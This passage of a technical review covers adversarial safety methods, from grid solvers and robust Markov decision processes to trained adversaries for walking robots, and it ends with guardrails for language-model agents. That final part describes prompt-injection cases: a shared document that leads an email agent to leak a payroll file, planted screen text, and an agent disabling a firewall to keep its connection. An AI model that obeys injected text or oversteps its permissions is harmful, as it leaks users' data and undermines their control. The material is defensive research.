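Weekly and Bayen measured the times for three and four variables. The times for five and six are extrapolated on the assumption that time grows in proportion to the number of cells, which is probably optimistic. The six-variable problem would not fit in the card's 20 GB of memory. Coarser grids help a little. With 31 cells per variable, the four-variable problem took only 16 milliseconds, but each cell covers a wider range of situations.

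This is why grids are limited to about five or six variables. A four-legged robot with three motors in each leg has 36 variables, counting positions, angles and their rates of change, so a grid with only ten cells per variable would have 10^36 cells. Weekly and Bayen say that their solver doesn't change the exponential growth. For systems with more than four variables, they recommend splitting the system into smaller parts or training a neural network to approximate V.

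A grid also gives an approximate answer, and the error can make unsafe states look safe. On a four-variable pursuit problem, the new solver's unsafe region was 7.1–7.5% smaller than that of an established program. Weekly and Bayen traced the gap to how the programs treated the grid's outer edge and how much numerical smoothing they applied. When both programs made the same choices, the difference was at most 0.6%. A filter built on the smaller region would have accepted some states that the other program classified as unsafe.

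### When the adversary sets the probabilities

An adversary can also choose the probability of each outcome instead of the outcome itself. This suits an agent that has estimated probabilities from data and doesn't fully trust them. The usual framework is the Markov decision process, in which an action in state s leads to a next state s′ with some probability and earns a reward r. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ.

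In a robust Markov decision process, the adversary picks the transition probabilities from an uncertainty set. *The Geometry of Robust Value Functions* (2022) credits the approach to Garud Iyengar and to Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, who published separately in 2005. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the model back to 1973. If U(s, a) is the set of distributions that the adversary may choose after action a in state s, the value of each state satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

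v(s) = max over a of [ min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′)( r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ) ]

To solve the equation, a program starts from any guess for v, computes the right-hand side for every state, uses the results as the new v, and repeats. Each sweep through the states multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 sweeps are enough to make the error a hundred times smaller.

Computing the minimum is the slowest part of each sweep. Suppose the nominal model P̂ gives an action a 90% chance of leading to an outcome worth 10 and a 10% chance of one worth 0, so the average is 9. A common choice of U is a Kullback-Leibler ball, which contains every distribution whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from P̂ (a measure of how easily one could distinguish the two from data) is at most ρ. With ρ = 0.1, the adversary can raise the chance of the bad outcome to about 26%, which lowers the average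 to 7.4. The report discusses how to choose ρ later.

With a thousand possible next states instead of two, the adversary has a thousand probabilities to set. A result from convex optimisation, the dual form, reduces this to a search over one number, λ:

min over P of E_P[V] = max over λ > 0 of [ −λ ln E_P̂[ e^(−V/λ) ] − λρ ]

V is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and E is an average under the distribution in its subscript. In the example, the best λ is about 8.8, which gives 7.4 as before. The adversary multiplies each nominal probability by e^(−V/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1, so bad outcomes become more likely.

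An outcome with a nominal probability of zero stays at zero, no matter how large ρ is. If the email agent's model is based on data with no planted requests and assigns them zero probability, this adversary cannot produce one.

### The price of independent choices

The robust Bellman equation depends on an assumption called rectangularity, which lets the adversary choose independently for each state and action.

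A hypothetical drone flies at 10 m/s to a point 3 km away and returns. A 5 m/s wind blows along the route in the same direction all day, but nobody knows which direction. Flying against the wind takes 600 seconds and flying with it takes 200, so the round trip takes 800 seconds either way. A rectangular adversary can reverse the wind at the halfway point, so the drone faces a headwind in both directions and the trip takes 1,200 seconds. Planning against this adversary would keep a drone with a 1,000-second battery on the ground, even though the wind cannot reverse and the drone has enough battery for the trip.

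Engineers accept this because the method doesn't work without the assumption. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and one unknown number p between 0 and 1. The agent is equally likely to start in either state. In the first state, its best action gives a reward of 1 − p. In the second, it can take a reward of 0 or gamble on a reward of 2p − 1. If p is the same in both states, the agent can gamble half the time in the second state and get an average reward of 0.25, whatever p is. If the adversary chooses p separately for each state, the agent can guarantee only 0.

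But if the agent is certain to start in the second state, it should never gamble, because p might be 0. So the right behaviour in the second state depends on whether the agent might have started in the first. An equation that finds the best action one state at a time cannot represent this dependence.

The general problem is also hard to compute. Grand-Clément shows this by adapting an earlier proof, using a puzzle that amounts to asking whether a tour can visit every town on a map once and return to its start. Each town becomes a state. The agent has no choices to make and earns a reward only in the starting town. The adversary sets the probability of travelling along each road, but the probabilities of arriving at any town must add up to 1, so its choices at one town limit its choices at others. Its best strategy is to keep the agent away from the start for as long as possible, which means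 sending it on a full tour if one exists.

Computing the worst case would therefore solve the puzzle, which is NP-hard. This means no known method solves it in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), even approximating the answer is NP-hard.

A shared unknown like the drone's wind direction is easy to handle, because the designer can try both directions and keep the worse result. The worst case becomes hard to compute when many unknowns constrain one another.

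One milder form of rectangularity, which Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem studied in 2013, lets the adversary choose separately in each state but not for each action. According to *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), an adversary that chooses for each state and action in effect sees the action before choosing, while one that chooses only for each state must commit before the agent acts.

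The email agent that could either verify a sender or scan an attachment could guarantee −10 against an attacker who saw its choice, and about −4.4 against one who didn't, by choosing at random. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance* describes another version in which the states share a small number of underlying factors, and the adversary chooses each factor independently. Both versions still allow an efficient calculation, though according to *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023), each robust Bellman step can require too much computation for practical use. Every sweep visits every state, so adding state variables increases the computation as much here as it does on a grid.

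### Opponents who cannot see everything

Minimax for chess assumes that both players see the whole board. In poker, each player's cards are hidden, and the chess method goes wrong. Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, explain why with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double whenever somebody plays scissors. The agent chooses first but keeps its choice hidden. Its scores are:

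| Agent plays | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | 2 | 0 |

Plain minimax assumes the opponent can see the choice, so it scores each move by the lowest number in its row. Rock's lowest number, −1, is the best of the three, so minimax always plays rock. An opponent who notices this will play paper every time. The best strategy is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%, which averages zero against anything the opponent does.

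Stopping the simulation early causes a different error. A chess program that runs out of time estimates what each position is worth under good play and treats the estimate as final. Here, if the opponent also plays 40/40/20, all three of the agent's choices are worth exactly zero. A search that stops after the agent's move rates always playing rock as highly as the correct mixture, because its estimate assumes that the opponent will not adapt.

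Brown and colleagues solve this by letting the opponent make one more choice where the simulation stops. The opponent picks one of several strategies for the rest of the game, and it must pick the same one in all situations that it cannot tell apart. In the small game, these strategies are the three columns of the table. The agent looks for the mixture of rows with the best result against that mixture's worst column and recovers 40/40/20.

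Full poker has far too many strategies to list, but a handful seems to be enough. In Modicum, a program by Brown and colleagues that plays two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the simulated opponent can choose among ten strategies at the end of the first betting round and four at the end of the second. The four are a rough approximation of optimal play for the whole game and three versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. The opponent chooses separately in each situation it can distinguish, so ten strategies and a hundred situations allow 10^100 combinations.

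In tests, Modicum played against two earlier champion programs, Baby Tartanian8 and Slumbot. Results are in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Version | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Precomputed strategy only | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Lookahead, one opponent strategy | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
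| Lookahead, several opponent strategies | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

The winning margins are small, and against Slumbot the intervals for the two kinds of lookahead overlap. Against Baby Tartanian8, allowing several opponent strategies turned a clear loss into a narrow win. The difference in computing is more striking, since Modicum needed 700 processor-core hours of preparation, compared with about 2 million for Baby Tartanian8. It played on a four-core processor at about 20 seconds a hand.

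Brown and colleagues prove that with enough opponent strategies the method finds an optimal strategy, but the proof is for two-player games in which the players' interests are exactly opposed. The method also needs a reasonable strategy for the whole game before it starts. Restarting the search partway through a game requires care because, as *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) points out, the value of a position in these games depends on how the players acted before reaching it. The agent therefore can't ignore earlier play as a chess program does.

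### When the agent's own observations may be false

The agent's sensors may also be wrong, whether through noise or because somebody has tampered with them. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, present a method for this called CARRL. It works with an agent that has already learned a neural network Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward of taking action a in state s. Normally the agent takes the action with the highest Q for the state it observes. With CARRL, it considers every true state within a distance ε of the observation and takes the action whose lowest Q is highest:

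a* = arg max over a of [ min over s within ε of the observation of Q(s, a) ]

Suppose a robot's sensor puts a pedestrian 3 m away and may be off by 1 m. The network's estimates might be:

| True distance | 2 m | 3 m | 4 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | −5 | 6 | 8 |
| Slow down | 3 | 4 | 4 |

An agent that trusts the sensor continues, because 6 is more than 4. CARRL compares −5 with 3 and slows down. Everett and colleagues stress that this differs from drawing a larger safety circle around the pedestrian, because Q also reflects how the pedestrian is likely to respond.

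Finding the exact minimum of Q is NP-complete, so CARRL computes a provable lower bound on it by passing ranges through the network layer by layer. A typical unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the input could be anything from −1 to 3, CARRL encloses the unit's output between two parallel lines. At an input of −1, the lower line gives −0.75, although the true output is 0. These gaps can add up over many layers, and then the agent guards against values that no state within ε would produce. The calculation is fast, however, and the technique it builds on can check a small image classifier in under 200 milliseconds.

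An earlier paper on the method, *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), tested it on a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps. The ordinary agent lasted 199 steps with clean observations and 141 with random noise. CARRL lasted 180 with the noise. The network had only two layers of four units, and the noise was random instead of hostile. The noise level was 0.25 and ε was only 0.05, so the guarantee apparently did not cover most of the errors that the agent faced, and the improvement does not test it.

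CARRL also looks only one step ahead. It relies on Q to estimate what happens after that, and the agent learned Q without an adversary, so the estimate assumes that later observations will be accurate. An attacker who shifts every observation by a little less than ε could, over many steps, lead the agent into a state that it would have avoided if it had planned for more than one false observation.

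## Training an adversary to stand in for the exact worst case

A four-legged robot has far too many state variables for engineers to compute the exact worst case on a grid, but they can train a neural network to play the adversary instead. Given the robot's current state, the network outputs a disturbance almost instantly. That disturbance may be milder than the true worst case, which can make a dangerous action look safe.

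### Learning from repeated matches

Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, train three networks together in a simulator. The safety policy controls the robot and tries to keep it out of the failure set. The disturbance policy picks disturbances and tries to make the robot fail. The critic estimates the smallest safety margin the robot will have from now on, given its state, its next action and the next disturbance. Training runs as follows:

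1. The safety policy practises without disturbances, and the disturbance policy then practises against that fixed version.
2. For each new match, the program draws a starting state and picks an opponent for the safety policy from a leaderboard of past disturbance policies. It favours those that have caused the most failures.
3. The program records every step of play and uses the records to correct the critic. It adjusts the disturbance policy to lower the critic's estimate and the safety policy to raise it.
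4. From time to time, all the safety policies on the leaderboard play all the disturbance policies. When a side has more policies than the leaderboard holds, its worst performer drops out.

The critic learns by moving its estimate towards a target:

y = (1 − γ) g′ + γ min{ g′, Q(x′, u′, d′) }

Here g′ is the margin after the step, Q(x′, u′, d′) is the critic's estimate for the step after that, and γ is just below 1. Suppose a car is 0.3 m from a wall and the critic predicts that the gap will shrink to 0.1 m. With γ = 0.9, the target is 0.03 + 0.09 = 0.12 m. As γ approaches 1, the target approaches the smaller of the two margins, which is what the exact backward calculation uses.

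The disturbance policy gets several updates for each update of the safety policy. This preserves the order of moves in the game, because the adversary can adapt to a safety policy that barely changes in the meantime. Without the leaderboard, the safety policy would train against only the latest adversary, and it might learn to brace against pushes from the left but forget how to handle pushes from the right.

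Training finds the harmful disturbances but not the limits on them. As Seo and Bajcsy point out, the designer still has to prescribe those.

### One simulated match per decision

Nguyen and colleagues trained their robots' policies this way, but with the reach-avoid score, which also requires the robot to reach a stable stance. Their filter then uses the trained policies while the robot walks.

The filter copies the robot's estimated state into a physics engine and simulates one match. The simulated robot takes the walking program's proposed action first, then follows the fallback policy for every later step. The disturbance policy attacks at every step, including the first. If the simulated robot loses, the fallback policy takes over from the walking program on the real robot.

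Each match covered up to three seconds of simulated time, in 300 steps. A computer beside the robot ran about 3.5 matches a second on a single processor core, and the robot followed the previous decision while it waited for the next. The wireless link caused about 70% of the delay, so Nguyen and colleagues expect the robot's own computer could compute each decision about as quickly.

If the adversary is optimal, one simulated match is enough to check a proposed action. With that action and the fallback policy fixed, the result depends only on the disturbances, and a robot that survives the worst permitted sequence of them will survive all the others. Checking every sequence would be infeasible, because even two possible pushes at each step allow about 10^90 sequences over 300 steps.

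### What a simulated loss proves

A trained adversary is rarely optimal everywhere, and its errors affect wins and losses differently. Suppose the car approaches a stopped truck at 20 m/s and brakes after one second. The adversary may impose a deceleration as low as 5 m/s², but a badly trained one picks 6.

| Truck's distance | Trained adversary picks 6 m/s² | True worst case, 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
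| 50 m | Collision | Collision |
| 55 m | Stops 1.7 m short | Collision at 7 m/s |
| 70 m | Stops 16.7 m short | Stops 10 m short |

At 50 m, the simulated car crashes on a permitted road surface. This proves that the action is dangerous, even though the adversary didn't pick the worst surface. At 55 m, the simulated car stops in time, but this doesn't prove that it would stop on the other permitted surfaces. The filter would therefore approve an action that can end in a crash.

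Nguyen and colleagues consider the proof of danger an advantage over using the critic alone. The critic outputs a number, and nobody can tell whether a low one reflects real danger or a network error. The match filter can log the fall it predicted each time it overrides the walking program, so engineers can decide whether they want the robot to guard against that fall.

The proof holds only inside the simulator, and it shows that this particular fallback policy fails, though a better one might have coped. It also requires a simulated fall. A filter that uses the reach-avoid score overrides the walking program even when the robot only runs out of time before reaching a stable stance, which does not show that anything bad would have happened.

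The proof rules out some false alarms but not the false wins that cause accidents. False wins can happen when the adversary is weak, because the filter is then less cautious than it should be. A weak fallback policy only makes the filter overly cautious.

### Comparing the trained adversary with an exact solution

Hsu and colleagues measured these errors on a simulated car with five state variables, just few enough to compute the exact solution on a grid. The car drove along a straight road 1.2 m wide with five obstacles. The exact solution needed 91 million grid cells and 0.7 GB of storage, while the networks needed 284 KB.

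Hsu and colleagues simulated a match against the trained adversary from each state in which the trained safety policy fails against the exact worst case. The simulated car survived in 12% of these matches, and a filter relying on the simulation would have been wrong in those cases.

They then tested three filters against the exact worst-case adversary, using 395 starting states in which the safety policy could keep the car safe but the ordinary driving program could not.

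| How the filter checks an action | Runs without a failure |
|---|---|
| Asks the critic whether the margin is positive | 94% |
| Simulates one match with the trained adversary | 99% |
| Checks every permitted disturbance, 50 steps ahead | 100% |

The match filter did much better than one might expect from the 12% figure, probably because it repeats the check as the car moves and so has more chances to catch a mistake. Requiring a margin of at least 0.05 instead of 0 also raised the critic filter to 100%, but someone has to find that threshold by trial and error.

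The third filter drops the trained adversary and simulates the safety policy with no disturbance. It surrounds the resulting path with a tube, as in tube control, and approves the action only if the whole tube avoids the failure set. Hsu and colleagues prove that the car then stays safe for at least one step beyond the horizon, and indefinitely if the tube ends inside a set where another controller can hold the car. The proof holds even if the safety policy is poor.

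This was the earlier filter that Nguyen and colleagues criticised as over-cautious. They dropped the tube and the guarantee it provided to get a less restrictive filter that could handle a walking robot.

### Tests on walking robots

Nguyen and colleagues tested the match filter on a Ghost Robotics S40, a four-legged robot. They compared it with a critic filter and with the walking program on its own. In one test, people tugged the robot with a rope as it walked towards a goal. In another, it crossed a small area with a 15-degree slope and two foam mounds, 5 cm and 15 cm high. Training had included pushes of up to 50 newtons but only flat ground.

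| | Match filter | Critic filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tugging runs without a fall | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Tugs withstood | 53 of 56 | 22 of 28 | 6 of 16 |
| Tugs of up to about 55 N withstood | 33 of 35 | 10 of 15 | 1 of 5 |
| Lowest peak force in a failed run | 52.7 N | 40.0 N | 41.4 N |
| Uneven-ground runs without a fall | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Average time to goal on uneven ground | 41.2 s | 33.5 s | 16.4 s |

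With the match filter, the robot fell only when the force exceeded the 50 N it had trained for, though in two cases only slightly. The critic filter failed at 40 N, within its limit. The results on uneven ground are harder to interpret, because the training did not guarantee success there. If the two filters were equally good, a split of ten against five would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The difference between seven and four tugging runs could easily be luck, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that no two tugs by hand are quite the same.

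On uneven ground, the robot took two and a half times as long with the match filter as without it, although the unfiltered average covers only the five runs that succeeded. The match filter was in control for 19% of the time steps, compared with 22% for the critic filter. In simulation, the match filter intervened more often when its horizon was shorter.

The match filter had a smaller advantage over a better controller. On a second robot, the Unitree Go2, the filter avoided a fall in eight of ten tugging runs, and the manufacturer's walking controller did so in seven. The robot did not fall with either one in the five runs where the force stayed below 50 N. With the filter, it withstood a tug of 215 N, compared with 134.7 N with the manufacturer's controller.

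A separate test measured how much training against the adversary helped. The safety policy trained this way withstood at least 100 N from each of four directions on the S40, while a policy trained with random disturbances fell at 43 N from its weakest direction. Nguyen and colleagues explain that each disturbance consists of six numbers, three for the force and three for where it acts, and that random sampling seldom hits the worst combination. But adversarial training alone was not enough. A policy trained with an adversary but scored only on avoiding falls overreacted and flipped the robot over almost immediately.

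### An adversary trained against the filter itself

Nguyen and colleagues' hardest test was also in simulation. For each method, they trained a new adversary to make that method fail. They played 1,000 games for each pairing, from the same starting states, and recorded how often the robot avoided failure.

| Method | Random disturbances | Adversary trained against this method | Adversary trained against the match filter |
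|---|---|---|---|
| Match filter | 84–89% | 3% | 3% |
| Critic filter | 86% | 44% | 10% |
| Safety policy alone | 85–88% | 37% | 17% |
| Walking program alone | 3% | 0% | 0% |

The match filter succeeded in 84–89% of games under random disturbances, but in only 3% against its own adversary. The random disturbances were sampled either across the whole permitted range or only at its extremes. The starting states were the same in all these tests, so they cannot explain the fall to 3%. Some may still have been very hard to recover from, since even random disturbances caused failures in more than a tenth of games.

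Nguyen and colleagues offer a favourable interpretation, arguing that the match filter was so robust that its adversary had to learn unusually strong attacks, which also worked on every other method. The last column supports this, since the critic filter survived 44% of games against the adversary trained for it but only 10% against the one trained for the match filter.

But those two figures also show that an adversary trained for one purpose can miss most of the possible failures. The critic filter's own adversary was far from the worst case, and another training run might find a stronger adversary against the match filter too. So 3% is the lowest safe rate anyone has found in this test, and the true worst case could be lower.

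The filter's decisions also appear to be part of the problem. In the table, the safety policy survived 17% of games against the same adversary when it controlled the robot throughout. So in at least 14% of games, the robot would probably have stayed up if the filter had never let the walking program act. Most of the remaining failures would have happened anyway, because the safety policy usually lost to this adversary too.

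The match filter fails the elevator standard that Nguyen and colleagues favour. The results support the narrower claim that it protects a robot well against pushes that nobody has optimised to defeat it. That covers most accidental bumps, but not an attacker who can practise against the filter. Nguyen and colleagues say that it should not be the only protection in a system where a failure would be catastrophic.

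### Later training methods and guarantees

Newer work has improved the training and the critic filter, so the critic filter in the 2024 comparison is now out of date. Because the 2026 studies below do not repeat the tugging or terrain tests, the 2024 results remain the best evidence from physical tests for a filter that simulates a match.

*MAGICS* (2024) changes how the three networks learn so that each network's update accounts for how the others will respond. It includes a proof that training converges to an equilibrium if it starts close enough to one. The equilibrium is local, so no small change to the disturbance policy would make it more harmful, but a very different policy might be.

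A trained adversary may also work against only one opponent. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training the adversary against safety policies saved from several training runs. The adversary also receives the robot's proposed action before responding, so the filter can use the adversary to judge many candidate actions.

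Their filter replaces the simulated match with a condition on the critic:

min over d of Q(x, u, d) ≥ β(V(x))

V(x) is the current worst-case margin, and β sets how much of it must remain after one step. If β(V) = 0.9V and the margin is 10 cm, the robot must keep at least 9 cm. Among the actions that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the walking program proposed. It therefore makes small corrections early, whereas a switching filter intervenes only when the margin is almost gone and a small error in the critic can cause a fall.

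In 50 trials on a simulated Go2, with pushes of up to 50 N, this filter prevented every failure. A critic filter that switched at the last moment kept the robot safe in 38% of trials, and the unfiltered robot was safe in 16%. However, the test used the same adversary that the new filter uses to check actions, so the filter could predict exactly what it would face. An adversary trained to beat the filter would be a much harder test, which Oh and colleagues do not report for the Go2. Their proof for the trained filter covers only disturbance policies close to the one the filter uses.

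Other proofs have a similar gap between theory and the trained network. *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for tasks where a robot must stay safe after reaching its target. For example, a robot jumping a 25 cm gap must land in a way that lets it stay upright. The method first finds the landing states from which the robot can remain safe, then looks for a safe way to reach them. A real Go2 made the jump with this filter. However, the proof that the robot can always finish the task assumes exact values, while the robot used trained approximations.

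*LEAP-CBF* (So, Yu and Fan, 2026) measures safety by the least total effort an adversary would need to make the robot fail. It fixes the fallback policy before the last round of training, so only the adversary has to learn. This simplifies the problem, but the filter will still overestimate how safe the robot is if the trained adversary causes failure with more effort than necessary. *LEAP-CBF* states that its guarantees apply to the exact measure and that the trained version was checked only by experiment. *Shield-Loco* (2026), which uses full physics rollouts to adjust where a legged robot puts its feet, also offers no theoretical guarantee of safety.

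The tube filter for the five-variable car still has the strongest guarantee among these trained systems, because its proof does not depend on a trained adversary. Oh and colleagues suggest adding checks after training, either by calibrating the critic on test data or by simulating matches as the robot runs. Losing a simulated match would again prove that the robot is in danger, but winning one would still not prove that it is safe.

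### Training a competitive robot with its filter

The robot crossed the uneven ground slowly, which raises the question of whether a filter must slow a robot down. The walking program in those tests had not learned to work with a filter. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, trained a robot's program and its filter together in a game where a robot that hesitates loses.

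Two Go2 robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 × 3 m field, and each tries to reach the other's line. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Wu and colleagues first used MAGICS to train a safety filter against an opponent that tries only to make the robot break these rules. They then trained the playing policy with the filter switched on, so the filter's corrections were part of the game the policy learned to play. The robot kept the same filter after training.

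Wu and colleagues compared this with four ways of teaching safety and play together, and also added the filter to each of those policies after training. The results below include the strongest unfiltered alternative, which ends a training game when a robot breaks a rule. They tested both the game with equal roles and one in which one robot attacks and the other defends.

| Method | Wins, equal roles | Safe games, equal roles | Wins, attack and defence | Safe games, attack and defence |
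|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter during training and play | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Training ends at a violation, no filter | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Same policy, filter added for play | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |

Adding the filter only for play reduced the existing policy's win rate in the attack-and-defence game by 22 percentage points and made it no safer. Wu and colleagues think such combinations do poorly because the policy keeps proposing unsafe actions that the filter has to correct. A policy that trains with the filter learns to avoid those corrections. Training with the filter might therefore recover some of the time lost on uneven ground, though nobody has tested this with the match filter.

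Wu and colleagues also prove that perfect filters don't make a player easier to beat if both players use only safe policies. A perfect filter blocks every unsafe action and leaves every safe one unchanged. Every safe strategy therefore remains available, so a player with no better safe strategy in the filtered game has none in the original game either.

With their trained filter, about one game in ten still ended in a violation. To measure how easy each policy was to beat, they looked for its strongest opponent among the nine methods in the tournament. The new policy's strongest opponent had a win rate 11 percentage points higher than its loss rate, compared with 54 to 75 points for the strongest opponents of the other policies. But that opponent had not trained specifically to beat the new policy, and Nguyen and colleagues' stress test suggests that one with that training could do considerably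 better.

The robot also played against a human, in ten trials as attacker and ten as defender. It achieved its goal in seven trials in each role, and avoided violations in eight trials as attacker and nine as defender. One of the other methods had no violations in its ten trials as defender, but it never stopped the human from scoring.

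## Putting an imagined attacker inside a language-model agent

The simulated adversary in the robot tests chose six numbers at each step, but an attacker who wants an email agent to leak a file writes text and can put it in a web page, a calendar invitation or a shared document. No grid or tube covers all those possible moves, so designers use language models to imitate the tools, judge the results and sometimes write the attacks.

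The guardrail works much like the robot's filter. The agent proposes a tool call, such as opening a document or sending a message. Before the call runs, the guardrail simulates what would follow and checks whether the outcome is in the failure set. It then allows the call, returns it to the agent for revision, or blocks it.

Designers handle the simulation step in two ways, which are easy to confuse. With consequence prediction, the guardrail estimates what will probably happen if the call runs. With attack simulation, it works out what a hostile page, tool or user would do next. In the notation used earlier, consequence prediction computes

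J( f(s, a, d̂) )

where d̂ is the response that the world model considers most likely. Attack simulation computes

min over d in D of J( f(s, a, d) )

If 99 in 100 shared documents are harmless, consequence prediction returns the score for a harmless document, because that is the most likely case. Only attack simulation is worst-case lookahead, and most published guardrails for tool-using agents do not use it.

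Consequence prediction can still stop attacks when the hostile text is already on the screen. The guardrail can process that text too and may detect that the agent's next action would carry out the attacker's instruction. But it does not account for hostile text the agent has not yet encountered.

### The email agent opens a shared document

Suppose the owner asks the email agent to send the current budget to a colleague, Dana, and explains that a shared document names the right file. People outside the company can edit that document. The agent proposes to open it. (The example and its scores are illustrative.)

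The designer lets the adversary write anything in the document but does not let it change the owner's request or the agent's tools. The failure set contains every state in which someone has received a file they are not allowed to see. The guardrail passes a plan if the lowest score it finds is zero or more. After three failed plans, it blocks the call and asks the owner which file to send.

In the first simulation, an attacker model writes a version of the document with a request to send the payroll file to an outside accountant. A copy of the agent reads it and sends the file inside the simulation. The guardrail returns the plan to the agent with this result.

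The agent now proposes to open the document with permission to email only Dana. The first hostile document no longer works, but the adversary can adapt to the new proposal, so the guardrail has to run the attacker model again. This time the attacker model writes a document claiming that Dana needs the payroll file. The copy of the agent sends it to her, although she is not allowed to see it.

The third plan restricts both the recipient and the folder. Under these restrictions, the worst document the attacker model can find makes the agent send last year's budget, a mistake the owner can easily correct.

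| Plan | Score, honest document | Worst simulated document | Score, worst document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open with all tools available | 10 | Payroll file goes to an outsider | −200 |
| Email only Dana | 10 | Payroll file goes to Dana | −60 |
| Email only Dana, only budget files | 9 | Dana gets last year's budget | 2 |

The guardrail passes the third plan, and only then does the agent open the real document.

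With consequence prediction, the first plan would probably pass, because opening a shared document usually just brings up some notes. If the agent then read a hostile document and proposed sending the payroll file, the guardrail could still block that action. This later check takes less computation because it deals with one real document instead of many imagined ones, but it fails if the document misleads the guardrail as well as the agent. Attack simulation lets the agent give up permissions it doesn't need before it reads anything an attacker could have written.

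### Guardrails that predict consequences

In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a guardrail for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. It is meant to catch actions that look harmless but cause damage later. In one case they observed, an agent setting up a Python project changed the computer's own version of Python. This got the project running but broke the package manager and other services that relied on the old version.

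Before the agent starts, a language model reads the relevant safety documents, extracts the rules and merges duplicates. SafePred adds a general rule that every action must serve the user's task. It then checks each proposed action as follows:

1. The world model, which is also a language model, receives the current screen as text, the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan, the rules and up to seven recent steps.
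2. It predicts in ordinary language how the screen will change and how the action will affect the rest of the task, including anything that would be hard to undo.
3. It lists the rules that the action would break, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score.
4. If the score is within a set limit, the action runs. Otherwise the world model explains the risk, and the agent revises its plan and tries again, up to a maximum number of attempts.

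In one test, an agent had to indent some lines of code while planted text on the screen told it to stop. The agent proposed to give up. The world model predicted that the task would end unfinished, listed two broken rules and advised the agent to ignore the text and carry on.

SafePred makes both predictions directly from the current screen, without listing possible attacks or running long rollouts. Chen and colleagues argue that an injection can arrive at any stage, so no simulation of limited length can cover every case, and that a world model drifts when it predicts many steps ahead. A rollout would indeed miss some injections, but a single forecast misses even more of those that have not yet appeared.

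The SafePred experiments used an agent running on GPT-4o, now an old model. The OS-Harm benchmark has 100 tasks that involve planted instructions or the agent's own mistakes, and the WASP benchmark has 84 web tasks with planted instructions. HarmonyGuard is an earlier guardrail that checks actions against rules without predicting their consequences.

| Guardrail | OS-Harm: obeyed rules | OS-Harm: finished task | WASP: obeyed rules | WASP: finished task |
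|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred helps an agent finish more tasks, which is unusual for a guardrail. The advice it gives after rejecting an action probably explains much of this, because it judges actions only slightly more accurately than HarmonyGuard (90.6% correct against 89.5% on recorded WASP runs). When Chen and colleagues removed the explanation of the risk, the agent still obeyed the rules on every task with long-term risks but finished only 15.9% of them.

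The results are less impressive for delayed harm, which SafePred was designed to address. In the 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, the agent obeyed the rules in 41 without a guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred. The paper gives a completion rate of 35% for these tasks, but that appears to be the rate for all 100. With SafePred, the agent finished 35 tasks overall, including 24 with short-term risks. That leaves 11 of the 44 with long-term risks, one more than it finished without a guardrail.

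SafePred also raised the average number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) per task from about 133,000 to 248,000 and roughly tripled the delay. Its main failure was treating hostile text as an ordinary warning.

*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that hides dangerous tools before an agent can try to use them. The guardrail runs on the server that supplies the tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. When the agent makes a call, a trained world model predicts the resulting state. If that state is unsafe, the guardrail blocks the call. Otherwise, it lets the call run and then hides any tools that could cause irreversible harm if used in the new state. In one example, an agent with administrator access disables a firewall to keep its connection open. When the guardrail hides the tool for disabling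 the firewall, the agent configures specific ports instead.

Wang and colleagues describe this as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds. The two players are the guardrail and the agent, and they cooperate. Because the game has no attacker, it isn't worst-case lookahead, despite the similar structure.

Their formal rule allows an action only if it has zero chance of reaching an unsafe state. They state that such an action always exists outside the unsafe region, but this holds only if the outcome of every tool call is certain. They define the unsafe region as failure states and states where every action is certain to lead to failure. A state where every action has a 50% chance of failure is therefore outside the region, yet it has no allowed action. An attacker who may or may not have tampered with a document creates this kind of uncertainty.

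On ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model imitates the tools, SafeMCP raised a GPT-4o agent's safety score from 0.42 to 0.99 and lowered its utility score from 0.25 to 0.22. Utility fell more with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 0.54 to 0.42, while safety rose from 0.63 to 0.94. On AgentHarm, a benchmark that mixes harmful and benign requests, SafeMCP's over-blocking rate on benign requests was 0.01. Wang and colleagues built their training data with tools from both benchmarks, so these results are little evidence of how well SafeMCP works with unfamiliar tools.

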